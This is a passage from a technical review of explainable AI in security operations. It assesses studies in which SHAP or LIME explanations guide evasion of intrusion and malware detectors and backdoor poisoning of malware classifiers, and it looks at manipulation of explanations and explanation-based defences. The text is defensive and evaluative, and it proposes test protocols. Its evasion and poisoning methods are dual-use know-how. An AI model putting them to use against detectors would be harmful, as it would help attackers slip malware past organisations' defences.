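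These rates probably overstate the danger to a large company. The researchers fine-tuned each detector on traffic from their own small network, where harmless activity consisted of a few simple tasks, so the detectors may have learned superficial differences that are easy to imitate. They also acknowledge that real attackers often can't see a detector's scores. And they didn't compare their method with others, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

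*Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) reports similar rates for malware, 94% on a larger dataset and close to 100% on a smaller one. The attacker had full access to the detector.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere with the detector's training. Security vendors often train malware detectors on files that the public submits. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer et al., 2020) studies an attacker who uses SHAP to help choose a pattern, then submits harmless files containing it. Other antivirus products correctly label these files benign, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the labels. The detector learns to associate the pattern with harmless software, and malware that contains it can then get through.

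An attacker with full knowledge and free choice of values needed a pattern of only eight of the 2,351 features. After the researchers added poisoned files equal to 1% of the training data, a tree-based detector recognised fewer than 3% of the malicious files with the pattern, down from 100%. Its performance on other files barely changed, so the vendor would have little reason to suspect an attack. A neural network was harder to poison and required larger patterns.

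Severi and colleagues then weakened the attacker in several ways. When the attacker used SHAP values from a surrogate of a different type, detection of the marked malware still fell by about 82%. It fell much less when the attacker also had to keep the program working, which left only 17 features to change, and the tree-based detector still caught about 55% of the marked files. The weakest attacker, who also had only a fifth of the training data, lowered detection by about 11% with 1% of files poisoned and by about 40% with 4% poisoned.

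The main comparison doesn't measure how much SHAP helped the attacker, because all three strategies used it. Severi and colleagues note that one of their SHAP rankings closely resembles the feature importance that tree-based models already provide. An attacker might have done fairly well using that feature importance instead of SHAP.

### Whose explanations did the attackers use?

The attackers in these studies mostly didn't depend on explanations that the defender could withhold, so the studies don't establish that showing explanations is dangerous.

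| Where the explanations came from | Studies | Would hiding the defender's explanations have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| A surrogate that the attacker trained | Rosenberg and colleagues, some of Severi and colleagues' attackers | No |
| Queries to the detector for its scores | Okada and colleagues (2025), one of Severi and colleagues' attackers | No, although hiding the scores would have |
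| The attacker's full access to the detector | Okada and colleagues (2024), Severi and colleagues' strongest attacker | No |
| Explanations of the detector that reach the attacker | Mangiacapre and colleagues | Possibly |

A company that removed every SHAP chart from its analysts' screens would still face the attackers in the first three rows.

An attack developed on a surrogate may fail against the real detector. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) notes that attacks often fail to transfer between different types of model, such as neural networks and sets of decision trees. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), attacks that followed the gradients of a model with different inputs evaded detection in 0.3% of cases. A trial-and-error attack reached 50.8%, but only against the attacker's own stand-in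 for the detector.

The attacker also needs suitable training data. Public collections contain plenty of malware, and Rosenberg and colleagues trained both their models on files from the same collection. But nobody publishes records of one company's VPN sessions, so an outsider's surrogate of a detector trained on them would probably be poor. A leaked explanation from such a detector could therefore help an attacker more than one from a malware scanner. Experiments on public datasets may underestimate the harm from leaks and overestimate what attackers can do without them.

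### Added evasion

What the company needs to know is how much its own explanations would help. Added evasion is the evasion rate of an attacker who sees explanations minus the rate of the same attacker without them:

$$\text{added evasion}=P(\text{evades}\mid\text{explanations})-P(\text{evades}\mid\text{no explanations})$$

Both attackers must have the same knowledge, the same number of queries and the same limits on what they can change. Suppose a company gives three kinds of attacker 1,000 malicious sessions each, with and without its explanations. The results are invented:

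| Attacker | Without explanations | With explanations | Added evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate, 20 queries | 4% | 22% | 18 points |
| Good surrogate, 20 queries | 31% | 39% | 8 points |
| Full copy of the detector | 93% | 93% | 0 points |

The last attacker has by far the highest evasion rate but gains nothing from being given the explanations, because anyone with a copy of the detector can produce them. A paper that reported only "93% evasion with explanations" would make the explanations look very harmful.

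Several studies come close to measuring how much explanations help an attacker evade an intrusion detector. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) compared the same kind of attack with and without explanations to guide it. The guidance lowered the attacked models' accuracy by a further 13.4% on average. Evasion was almost complete on a malware dataset with only yes-or-no features. There, the explanations limited the attacker to changes that helped, and each change took a single step. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) found that attacks guided by explanations beat an existing attack in almost every test, but the targets were models that judge whether two pieces of program code are similar, not intrusion detectors.

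The most relevant study of a network detector is by Mangiacapre and colleagues. Their detector reads six values from each of a connection's first ten packets. They used SHAP explanations to find the values that most influenced the detector, then altered those values in malicious records they had not used to compute the explanations. Changing a single value evaded the detector in 94 of 100 cases, compared with 54 of 100 when up to three values were altered at random, one at a time.

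The difference is 40 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 29 to 51, though Mangiacapre and colleagues don't make clear whether both attackers worked on the same 100 connections. More importantly, the random attacker started afresh with every connection, even though some of the 60 values changed the verdict every time it tried them. An attacker who recorded what worked would soon have found these values and done much better than 54%. The explanations may mainly have saved the attacker some failed attempts, which is still useful if each attempt risks an alert.

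However, comparing an attack with random changes is much better than making no comparison. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measured how often attacks evaded detection without using explanations, and compared them with random noise of the same size. In one test, an attack on an XGBoost detector succeeded 64.7% of the time and noise 26.1%. In another, noise fooled a different model almost as often as the attack did, so a high evasion rate there mostly shows that the model is fragile.

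None of these experiments directly answers the company's question. To answer it, researchers would have to give two equally capable attackers a surrogate and let both generate explanations of it, then show only one of them the company's own explanations. They should also report how many attempts each attacker needed, since an explanation that cuts the number from 200 to five is a real help even if both attackers eventually succeed.

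### Changing a record is easier than changing traffic

Most experiments directly change the numbers in a record. A real attacker can change only the traffic from which the monitoring software calculates the record, and must keep the attack working. One change to the traffic may alter a dozen features, and some features depend partly on how the victim's computer responds.

Mangiacapre and colleagues allowed only values that a real packet could have, but they only edited records and didn't send the altered traffic. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* let the attacker change every feature, so its results show weaknesses in the models that an attacker may not be able to exploit using real traffic.

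El-Mahmoud and colleagues ran two standard gradient-based attacks on network detectors, then repaired the altered records so that they obeyed the protocol's rules. For changes of a given size, the repairs lowered the attacks' success rates by 12.2 and 15.8 percentage points. The rate might fall less for an attacker who searched only for valid records from the start. The study's success rate also counts every correct verdict that becomes wrong, including when the detector starts to flag harmless traffic, so it measures more than evasion. And a record can obey all the rules but describe an attack that no longer works.

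Severi and colleagues found that an attacker could directly edit only 35 of the 2,351 features used to detect malware, and only 17 of those without affecting other features. An explanation that ranks the other 2,334 shows the attacker which features the detector relies on, but not how to change them.

These obstacles don't make a detector safe, as Okada and colleagues showed by altering traffic. But an evasion rate measured on edited records should count as an upper estimate unless the researchers also ran the attack.

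### The same search in the defender's hands

Defenders can use all of these methods too. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) presents its search for inputs that evade a detector as a security test that helps a designer choose between models before deployment. The designer's job is easier than the attacker's because the designer has full access to the detector, has real traffic to test it on and doesn't need to hide.

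Mangiacapre and colleagues changed a value whose typical setting in the dataset's harmless traffic never occurred in its attacks. This difference looks more like an accident of data collection than a property of attacks. SHAP ranked that value first, so a maintainer who saw the chart could have questioned the training data before anyone exploited the weakness.

Attribution can also show why an attack fails. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an attack that altered part of a malicious file's header evaded a detector in only 0.1% of cases. Attribution assigned 0.8% of the total score to the header and 86% to the body. But the first four kilobytes alone were enough to classify files almost perfectly, so the scores did not fully show which parts of a file could reveal that it was malicious.

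Okada and colleagues suggest adding altered attacks to the training data. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) uses explanations to look for signs of evasion. Defences like these need testing against attackers who know about them.

Explanations can help defenders find and repair a detector's weaknesses. This is a good reason to produce them, but a maintainer can study them without showing them to every analyst or customer. Defenders also gain this advantage only if someone makes the repair. A SOC that buys a closed product may discover a weakness but be unable to retrain the detector, and until the vendor retrains it, the explanation is more useful to an attacker.

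Removing the suspicious feature may not be enough either, because other features can carry the same information, as Tolay found. After such a repair, the maintainer should rerun the evasion test on the new detector, letting the attacker choose different features.

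## Testing explanations and explanation-based defences under attack

Rerunning an evasion test shows whether an attacker can still change the repaired detector's verdict. But an attacker may also want to change the explanation so that an analyst closes a real alert, or keep it unchanged so that nobody notices the evasion. A SOC that relies on explanations has to test for both of these attacks too.

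### Two attacks on an explanation

Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a systematic account of such attacks, group them by what the attacker changes:

| | Explanation stays | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stays | No attack | Prediction-preserving attack |
| Verdict changes | Explanation-preserving attack | Dual attack |

A prediction-preserving attack misleads the analyst about why a correct alert was raised. For example, an attacker could alter the VPN session so that it still scores 0.94, but the attribution gives +0.41 to the hour and +0.09 to the failed logins, the reverse of the original. The attack succeeds if the Tier 1 analyst sees a login at an odd hour, learns that the employee is travelling, and closes the alert.

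An explanation-preserving attack hides tampering from anyone who checks the explanation for it, such as a threat hunter who samples sessions the detector has cleared. SHAP scores and a fixed baseline add up to the detector's output, so the scores can't all stay the same when the output drops, but their proportions can. If every score in the VPN attribution halves, the output falls from 0.94 to 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.5, and the chart keeps its shape. Noppel and Wressnegger ignore overall scale when they compare explanations, so they would treat the original and halved attributions as identical.

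If $F(x)$ is the verdict on record $x$, $h(x)$ its explanation and $\tilde x$ the altered record, a prediction-preserving attack succeeds when

$$F(\tilde x)=F(x),\quad d_X(x,\tilde x)\le\delta,\quad d_E(h(x),h(\tilde x))>\varepsilon$$

and an explanation-preserving attack succeeds when

$$F(\tilde x)\neq F(x),\quad d_X(x,\tilde x)\le\delta,\quad d_E(h(x),h(\tilde x))\le\varepsilon$$

Here $d_X$ measures the distance between records and $d_E$ the distance between explanations. A tester can report the share of records on which each attack succeeds.

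The result depends on the choice of $d_E$. One option is the overlap between the top $k$ features. Another is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. When the hour and the failed logins swap scores in the VPN attribution, the top five features stay the same, so the overlap is 1.0 and a test that used only this measure would miss the attack. Kendall's correlation is 0, because five of the ten pairs reverse.

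Giving all similar records nearly the same explanation makes explanations harder for an attacker to change, but it can also make it easier to reverse a verdict with a small alteration that leaves the explanation nearly unchanged. Some definitions of robustness therefore require similar explanations only for similar records with the same verdict.

Post-hoc explanations come from a separate method, such as SHAP or LIME, and researchers have manipulated such explanations of network detectors in experiments. The survey *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024) warns that this manipulation can affect users' trust. Warnecke and colleagues concluded in 2019 that explanation methods are vulnerable, but they expected attacks to be harder on security data, where many features are either present or absent and can't change by a tiny amount. An attacker may also tamper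 with the model itself, which *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists as a separate type of attack. This matters to a SOC that buys its detector from someone else.

### Using attributions to spot altered traffic

Some researchers use explanations as a defence. They reason that a small change to a record may cause a much larger change in its attribution, which software could detect. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019) tried this on images, using SHAP values for the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer. An altered picture of a car looked the same as the original but had a different pattern of SHAP values.

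Two recent studies apply the idea to network traffic and generate altered records with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In a single step, FGSM shifts every feature by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, depending on which direction would increase the detector's error $\mathcal{L}$: $x'=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L})$.

Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, trained a neural network to detect attacks in CICIoT2023, the dataset that Tolay had examined. For each record they computed a "fingerprint" of 39 SHAP values, one for each feature. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, on fingerprints of unaltered records only. It should reconstruct familiar fingerprints well and strange ones badly. If $\phi(x)$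 is the fingerprint and $A$ the autoencoder, the defence flags a record when

$$\lVert\phi(x)-A(\phi(x))\rVert^2>0.02$$

The test used 10,000 unaltered records and 10,000 altered ones for each of three attacks. PGD repeats FGSM in small steps, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that reverses the detector's classification.

| | Fingerprint defence | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, FGSM | 52 | 1,023 |
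| Missed, PGD | 0 | 790 |
| Missed, DeepFool | 96 | 3,351 |
| Unaltered records flagged | 45 | 265 |

Accuracy under FGSM was 99.5%. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because Sharma and colleagues describe the comparison model both as trained on FGSM examples and as trained only on unaltered data.

Maseno and colleagues studied an LSTM and a GRU, a similar but simpler network for sequences. Each network read five consecutive flows and assigned the last one to one of ten classes. Both were about 96% accurate on unaltered data. Under FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.1$, accuracy fell to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU. To detect the alterations, the researchers measured how far the SHAP values had moved on average, which they call drift:

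$$D(x)=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\lvert\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')\rvert$$

$F$ is the number of features. The rule flags a case if the drift is large or if the top features before and after the change overlap too little. On 2,000 cases, the area under the ROC curve was 0.70 for the LSTM and 0.73 for the GRU. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. The areas had been 0.82 and 0.75 on 100 cases, and a model trained to combine several measures of change reached 0.88 and 0.87.

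A SOC couldn't use this rule as it stands, because the formula requires both $x$ and $x'$, the record before and after the attacker changed it, and the SOC receives only $x'$.

The study's labels are also a problem. In the smaller test, a case counted as positive only if the alteration had changed the verdict, so the negative cases were altered records too. The larger test seems to have labelled cases the same way, because its figures imply that 37% of cases were positive for the LSTM and 47% for the GRU, the same as the shares of verdicts that FGSM changed. Anyone with both the original and altered records could get a perfect score by comparing their verdicts, without using SHAP. The results show that large shifts in attribution tend to accompany changed verdicts, but they don't show that the shifts reveal altered traffic. Some of the study's numbers are also inconsistent. For example, the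 GRU's F1 score for denial-of-service attacks under FGSM is 0.78 in a table and 0.14 in the text.

### Would these defences work on a real network?

Neither study used an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, so both are poor tests of their defences. In the fingerprint study, the attacker had full access to the detector but did not try to keep the fingerprint normal. Maseno and colleagues say they didn't test attackers who take the explanation into account.

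Such attackers would probably do better. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) showed that someone who tampers with a model can control both its verdicts and its explanations, and so hide traces the attack would otherwise leave. The experiments include an Android malware detector. Noppel says defences against such attacks are scarce and proposes one that trains the model on inputs altered to change its explanations.

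Many of the altered records probably couldn't exist as real traffic, because FGSM shifts every feature separately. In Maseno and colleagues' data, each category is coded as a number, so changing a protocol's code from 2 to 2.1 gives a value that matches no protocol. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues repaired such records, the attacks succeeded less often.

The fingerprints may therefore partly detect impossible records. After the PGD attack, the feature for Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, rose from 37th to 10th in importance. A few simple protocol rules might catch such records without SHAP values, but neither study compared the two approaches.

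The fingerprint study's feature ranking has two other problems. The feature Number ranked first under every attack, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign of robustness, but Tolay's analysis suggests that this stable rank may only reflect how the data were recorded. The SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool are also identical for all 39 features, which is very unlikely for two different attacks and looks like a copying error.

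If the false-alarm rate of 45 in 10,000 held on the example network, with its million flows a day, the defence would raise about 4,500 false warnings a day, four times the number of alerts the IDS already produces. Even if attackers had altered all 100 malicious flows, only about 2% of the warnings would be correct. If they had altered ten, about 0.2% would be.

The real false-warning rate could be much higher. According to the study's formula, the fingerprints come only from malicious records, so the "clean" test records are unaltered attacks. The detector labels a successful evasion benign, so the defence would have to find it among ordinary traffic, and the study doesn't report how often ordinary traffic would trigger a warning. Maseno and colleagues' rule flagged 15% of negative cases for the LSTM and 14% for the GRU. At such rates, the example network would get around 150,000 false warnings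 a day.

Speed matters more for an explanation-based defence than for triage, because the defence has to explain every flow, including those that raise no alert. At a million flows a day, one processor has 86 milliseconds for each. In Warnecke and colleagues' tests, SHAP took 4.8 seconds per explanation, so one processor would need about 56 days to explain a day's traffic. LIME took 0.21 seconds, so it would need about two and a half days.

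Sharma and colleagues recommend their defence for devices with limited resources, but they ran it on a powerful graphics processor and give no timings. They used DeepExplainer, a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT, which may well be fast enough. Maseno and colleagues found one form of SHAP so slow that they ran it on only 100 cases and used a faster form for the larger test.

### Do evenly spread attributions mean a more robust detector?

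Attributions might also help a team choose a robust detector before anyone attacks it. If a detector relies on two features, an attacker may only have to change those two. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested whether detectors are harder to evade when their attributions spread over many features. One of their measures of evenness is

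$$\mathcal{E}_2=\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\lvert r_i\rvert}{\max_i\lvert r_i\rvert}$$

where $r_1$ to $r_m$ are the attribution scores. It equals 1 when all the scores are the same size. For the five scores in the VPN attribution, it is $1.00/(5\times0.41)=0.49$.

The experiments used five types of detector, trained on two collections of Android apps, one from 2010–2012 and one from 2014–2016. The features record whether an app contains certain components, such as permission to send text messages. The attacker could only add components, since removing them might break the malware. One detector, Sec-SVM, limits the weight of any single feature. It caught slightly less malware under normal conditions, but evading it took more than 20 added features on average.

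Melis and colleagues computed attributions by multiplying each gradient by the feature's value. On the older apps, more even attributions went with greater robustness for all five detectors, with correlations from 0.47 to 0.80. The link was weaker on the newer apps, and for one detector the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.18. Plain gradients were unreliable, and in one case more even attributions went with less robustness (a correlation of −0.78).

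Part of the link may come from how they measured evenness. They always used 1,000 scores per app, most of them zero, so an app with more components could look more even. If many of those components are suspicious, the app may also start further above the detection threshold and be harder to disguise for that reason alone.

The result also depends on the attack. Suppose two linear detectors each use ten features. One gives every feature a weight of 0.1, and the other gives one feature 0.55 and the rest 0.05. Changing a single feature by a full unit moves the even detector's score by 0.1, but can move the uneven one's by 0.55. FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.1$ changes all ten features at once and moves both scores by 0.1, so evenness gives no protection against it. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply only to attacks that change a few yes-or-no features. Flow records mostly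 contain continuous numbers, so a network team can't assume that the result applies to them.

### A minimum test

A team should begin with a fixed attack, which takes little computation and is easy for others to repeat. FGSM alone is too weak, since in Maseno and colleagues' tests with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the LSTM's accuracy was 60% under FGSM but 33% under PGD. The team should discard altered records that break protocol rules or describe an attack that would no longer work, then measure how often the prediction-preserving and explanation-preserving attacks succeed. To test a defence, it also needs several days of ordinary traffic to count false warnings, and a simple rule check for comparison.

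The next step is an adaptive attack, carried out by someone who knows the detector, the explanation method and the defence. For a defence like the fingerprints, this tester succeeds only with a record that meets all three conditions:

$$F(\tilde x)=\text{benign},\qquad s(\tilde x)\le\tau,\qquad \tilde x\in\mathcal{V}$$

Here $s$ is the defence's warning score, $\tau$ is its threshold and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid records. The attack must also still work. El-Mahmoud and colleagues left even the simpler search for valid records that fool the detector to future work. If a defence catches 99% of fixed attacks and 35% of adaptive ones, the team should plan on 35%. It should also record the number of attempts, since a defence that only slows attackers may still be worth having.

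Finally, the team should check whether analysts notice a wrong explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people trusted a prediction more readily when it came with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely. It also notes that people can't reliably tell whether an odd explanation is caused by a fault in the explanation method or in the model.

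Twelve analysts could each judge 20 old alerts, 10 of them with altered explanations. Only the scores should change, while the verdict and displayed values stay correct, because analysts would too easily notice a chart that listed 3 failed logins beside a record with 14. Scores taken from another real alert of the same type would look plausible. The analysts should decide whether to close or escalate each alert and say whether anything about the explanation seems wrong. They don't have to find the cause, since the maintainer can investigate it.

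How often analysts object to correct explanations also matters. If they object to 40% of the wrong explanations and 35% of the correct ones, they can barely tell the two apart, and the SOC shouldn't rely on them to catch a manipulated explanation.

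## What the surveys of this literature cover and omit

A team planning such tests may want to see what others have tried, but there are too many papers to read. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, counted the articles on Google Scholar about explainability, learning and cybersecurity, and found 42 for 2015 and more than 2,600 for 2021. A survey can save a lot of reading, but its conclusions depend on which papers its authors chose and what they counted.

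### Which survey to read

Neupane and colleagues give a good first overview of methods for intrusion detection. They separate white-box models, such as small decision trees that people can read directly, from black-box models that need a separate explanation method. They also list the limitations of individual systems in tables, though some entries are out of date. For example, they list SHAP as unable to work in real time, but TreeSHAP explained 5,000 records in 1.5 seconds in Tolay's test.

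The survey by Nadeem and colleagues is more useful for working out who needs an explanation. It distinguishes users, designers and adversaries, and sorts papers by four purposes: helping users, checking the model, checking the explanations, and attacking. In *Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2022) also ran their own tests of explanation methods on detectors of unusual system logs, malicious PDF files and manipulated images. They then showed the results to four experts.

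Two reviews cover cybersecurity more broadly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (D'Almeida e Mendes and Rios, 2023) summarises 36 papers in a few lines each, so it is a handy index. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues, 2023) organises the literature by threat, which suits readers interested in a particular kind of attack.

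The most recent of these surveys to cover attacks that exploit explanations is Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for Industry 5.0 and Adversarial XAI*. "Industry 5.0" refers to factories where people work closely with robots and AI. The method section of the 2024 preprint, *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0*, omits the names of the databases, the search dates and the number of papers. The journal version includes all three, so it is the one to cite.

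| Survey | Main question | Search period | Works | Sorted by | On users | On attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neupane and colleagues | How can an IDS explain its output? | Not stated | Not stated | White-box or black-box model | Developers, defenders and investors need different explanations | They may tamper with explanations or training data |
| Nadeem and colleagues | Who uses explanations in security, and why? | From 2014, plus some older work | 75, from over 300 | User group and purpose | Only 14% of works include a user study | They can exploit explanations or manipulate them |
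| Bhusal and colleagues | Are explanation methods reliable and usable? | After 2010 | Not stated | Type of explanation method | Four experts found little they could act on | They can manipulate explanations or extract training data |
| D'Almeida e Mendes and Rios | Which methods do researchers use, and where? | Not stated (papers from 2018–2022) | 36 | Paper by paper | One question concerns how authors evaluate explanations | Not among the research questions |
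| Rjoub and colleagues | How can explanations help against each threat? | Not stated in the method | Not stated in the method | Threats and security issues | They expect more trust and fewer false alarms | Mainly as threats to detect |
| Khan and colleagues | How do explanations help and endanger an IDS? | January 2015 to October 2024 | 135 | When the explanation enters the modelling process | Human factors remain underdeveloped | A full section on attacks with and without explanations |

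### How the authors chose their papers

Nadeem and colleagues picked 75 papers to represent different problem areas, so their percentages could be quite different from those in a random sample of the field. Bhusal and colleagues favoured papers from leading venues, highly cited papers, work by active researchers and methods with public code. These criteria help to find influential methods but may miss a recent study in which a popular method failed.

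D'Almeida e Mendes and Rios required the exact phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" in their search of three databases, which returned 52 results. Of these, 21 met their criteria. They took another 15 papers from the references of an earlier review, so over 40% of their 36 papers came from that review.

Khan and colleagues describe their selection in the most detail. They started with 3,017 records, removed 1,605 duplicates, read 195 papers in full and kept 135. Only 23 of these used industrial datasets, so a factory owner should not take the title as a sign that most of the evidence comes from factories. (Their search period ends in October 2024, but they ran the searches in August and September.)

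The surveys also overlap. Marino and colleagues' 2018 paper on changing misclassified connections appears in at least four of them. Praise for a method in four surveys may therefore be based on a single experiment.

Survey authors can also draw opposite conclusions from similar literature. Neupane and colleagues recommend black-box models for intrusion detection because they consider these models more accurate. Nadeem and colleagues prefer models that people can read, and illustrate their case with public network data. Their black-box model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on attacks and on harmless traffic) of 86.4%, compared with 83.6% for a decision tree with only nine nodes. Both models relied on a flow's start time, which would be useless for future traffic. A maintainer could see this by reading the tree. One dataset can't settle the matter, but this result is a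 good reason to try a small tree before adopting a more complicated model.

### Usability and attacks as one problem

Nadeem and colleagues come closest to treating usability and adversarial risk together. They observe that users and adversaries interact with explanations in similar ways but with opposite intentions, so limiting adversaries' access takes special measures. They also criticise work that gives users explanations that adversaries can also access. But they discuss how explanations help users and how they help attackers in separate sections, and they don't measure how much the same explanation helps each group.

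Bhusal and colleagues propose a design that combines explanations and background knowledge with privacy protection. One option is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training record can influence the model, usually by adding noise. This could make it harder to learn from an explanation whether a client had suffered a certain attack, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from using a counterfactual to evade the detector. The researchers didn't test whether analysts would still find the protected explanations useful.

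Neupane and colleagues give attacks one short subsection. It covers attackers who alter explanations or training data, but not those who read an explanation and learn from it.

Khan and colleagues state the conflict most directly, concluding that no current approach keeps both transparency and security, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion. They report success rates of 85–94% for attacks that use SHAP and 88–92% for attacks that use LIME, and rate SHAP and gradient-based explanations as the most vulnerable. These figures don't show that explanations increased evasion, and many of the attackers produced their own explanations. One of the four papers they cite for the SHAP range, by Rosenberg and colleagues, found evasion rates of only 34–38% in its comparison.

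Khan and colleagues also rate rule-based explanations as less vulnerable, but elsewhere in their review they write that expert attackers could work out hand-written detection rules and bypass them. For example, an attacker who reads that ten failed logins in ten minutes trigger the VPN alert can easily stop at nine.

Studying the two problems together would require giving analysts and attackers the same explanation and measuring its effect on both. If a counterfactual helped analysts catch five more attacks in every hundred but helped attackers get eight more past the detector, the SOC would be better off without it, even if analysts liked it. Nadeem et al., Bhusal et al. and Khan et al. all describe parts of this problem, but none of them reports such a comparison.

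### Counting studies with people

Before their exercise with 12 analysts, Moosmann and colleagues searched for earlier studies in which SOC staff triaged alarms and explained their decisions. Google Scholar returned 257 documents from 2005 to 2025, including 74 peer-reviewed papers. Of these, 54 contained user studies, and the researchers added one more by hand.

Of the 55 studies, 34 used interviews, nine used surveys, seven were field exercises and four mixed several methods. (This breakdown accounts for only 54 studies.) Only 14 made clear that all their participants were SOC professionals. Designers can therefore use most of this literature to learn what people want, but far less of it to learn what analysts do with a real alert.

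Not all of the 55 studies test explainable AI, because the search accepted any form of "explain", a word that can appear in a paper about almost anything. After checking the papers, Moosmann and colleagues found only one earlier study that examined whether SOC practitioners could correctly explain their decisions. It had four participants and mainly tested a new tool.

In other ways the search was too narrow. A document had to contain a term from each of four groups:

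- a form of "security operations centre"
- a form of "explain"
- "false positive", "false alarm" or "false alert"
- "user study", "user survey", "questionnaire" or "interview"

The first two groups of search terms gave 4,160 results, and all four gave 257. The full search would miss a paper about "alert fatigue" that used none of the listed terms for false alarms, or a randomised trial that called its participants "security analysts" and never mentioned a SOC.

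Moosmann and colleagues' search missed a central study, in which ten SOC analysts assessed explainable AI, because the paper referred to "explainable alerts" rather than "false alerts". They found it only through the references of another survey. Their description of the study fits Eriksson and Grov's interviews about LIME and SHAP. The restriction to peer-reviewed papers would also exclude industry reports, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's experiment with 148 staff.

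A team repeating the search should run several looser searches, adding words such as "experiment", "trial", "analyst" and "triage", and then follow the references of the best papers. This will produce more irrelevant results, but the team can discard those more easily than it can notice that a relevant paper is missing.

### What has happened since the calls for user studies

Neupane and colleagues recommend three levels of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. Application-grounded evaluation tests experts on a real task, while human-grounded evaluation tests ordinary people on a simpler one. Functionally grounded evaluation uses mathematical measures and needs no participants. Nadeem and colleagues also call for studies with experts or lay people, and warn against showing only the cases where an explanation worked. The user studies in the papers they selected had a median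 of eight participants.

Bhusal and colleagues also recommend both measurements and human judgement, but they applied this advice loosely in their own expert evaluation. The four experts interpreted tables and images in interviews instead of making decisions about alerts. The malware expert would have used only the methods that ranked a certain feature about image positions first, which tests whether a method agrees with one expert's beliefs rather than whether its explanations are faithful to the model.

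Later researchers have partly followed the recommendations. The six security studies from 2025 and 2026 in the earlier table of experiments had between 6 and 167 participants, with a median of 18.5. These samples aren't representative either, but they include professionals making decisions about realistic alerts or handling live tickets, which is an improvement on asking a few people for their opinion of a chart.

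However, none of those six studies separated the effect of an explanation from that of the verdict, so anyone calling for further user studies should ask for a verdict-only group as well as more participants.

### Claims of trust and old accuracy figures

Many papers say that their explanations build trust, but the number of papers saying so isn't evidence that they do. Rjoub and colleagues, for example, write in their introduction that models able to explain their decisions can reduce false alarms and the need for human oversight. They offer this as a reason to study the subject, not as an experimental result.

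Several of the surveys include a paper by Mahbooba and colleagues with "enhance trust management" in its title. Neupane and colleagues describe its results as a ranking of features, a set of readable rules and the accuracy of a decision tree, none of which measures trust. Fifty papers with the same aim provide no more evidence of trust than one if none of them tests it on people. A reader can quickly check whether a paper's aim was tested this way by noting how many people took part, what they had to decide, and whether some of the detector's verdicts were wrong.

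Neupane and colleagues describe a test on CICIDS2017 in which a detector had an F1 score of 99.68% with all 78 features and 99.32% with 22 features chosen using security knowledge. Using fewer features barely lowered the F1 score on that dataset, but this does not show that an analyst understood the resulting explanations.

The scores also do not predict performance in a SOC, where attacks are much rarer than in test data. Neupane and colleagues warn that public datasets are unsuitable for systems that a SOC will deploy, and recommend testing on the organisation's own data.

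Khan and colleagues found that 35.6% of their 135 studies still relied on older benchmarks such as NSL-KDD and KDD-99. A detector's high score on such data is little evidence of how well it would handle current traffic, even when the survey reporting the score was published in 2025. Any figure that matters to a decision is worth checking in the original experiment. For example, Nadeem and colleagues report that Severi and colleagues' SHAP-guided attack succeeded up to three times as often as a method without explanations, but all three strategies in the original study's main comparison used SHAP.

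## Deciding what to explain, to whom and in how much detail

Because there is no published comparison, a SOC has to combine its own test results to decide what to explain. The decision also depends on who receives the explanation. An attribution that helps the maintainer find a flaw in the VPN detector may only slow down a Tier 1 analyst, and the person whose login the system has blocked could be the attacker.

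### Recipients and the least detail they need

*Explainable Security* (Viganò and Magazzeni, 2018) lists the people who might need or give explanations of a secure system, and the list includes the attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises in its *Machine learning principles* that each class of user should get only the detail it requires. For the VPN detector, that could mean the following:

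| Recipient | Use | Least detail that serves it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 analyst | Close or escalate the alert | The main facts (14 failed logins, a new address, 3.8 GB sent), with links to the logs and the travel calendar | Moderate: many people see it and paste it into tickets |
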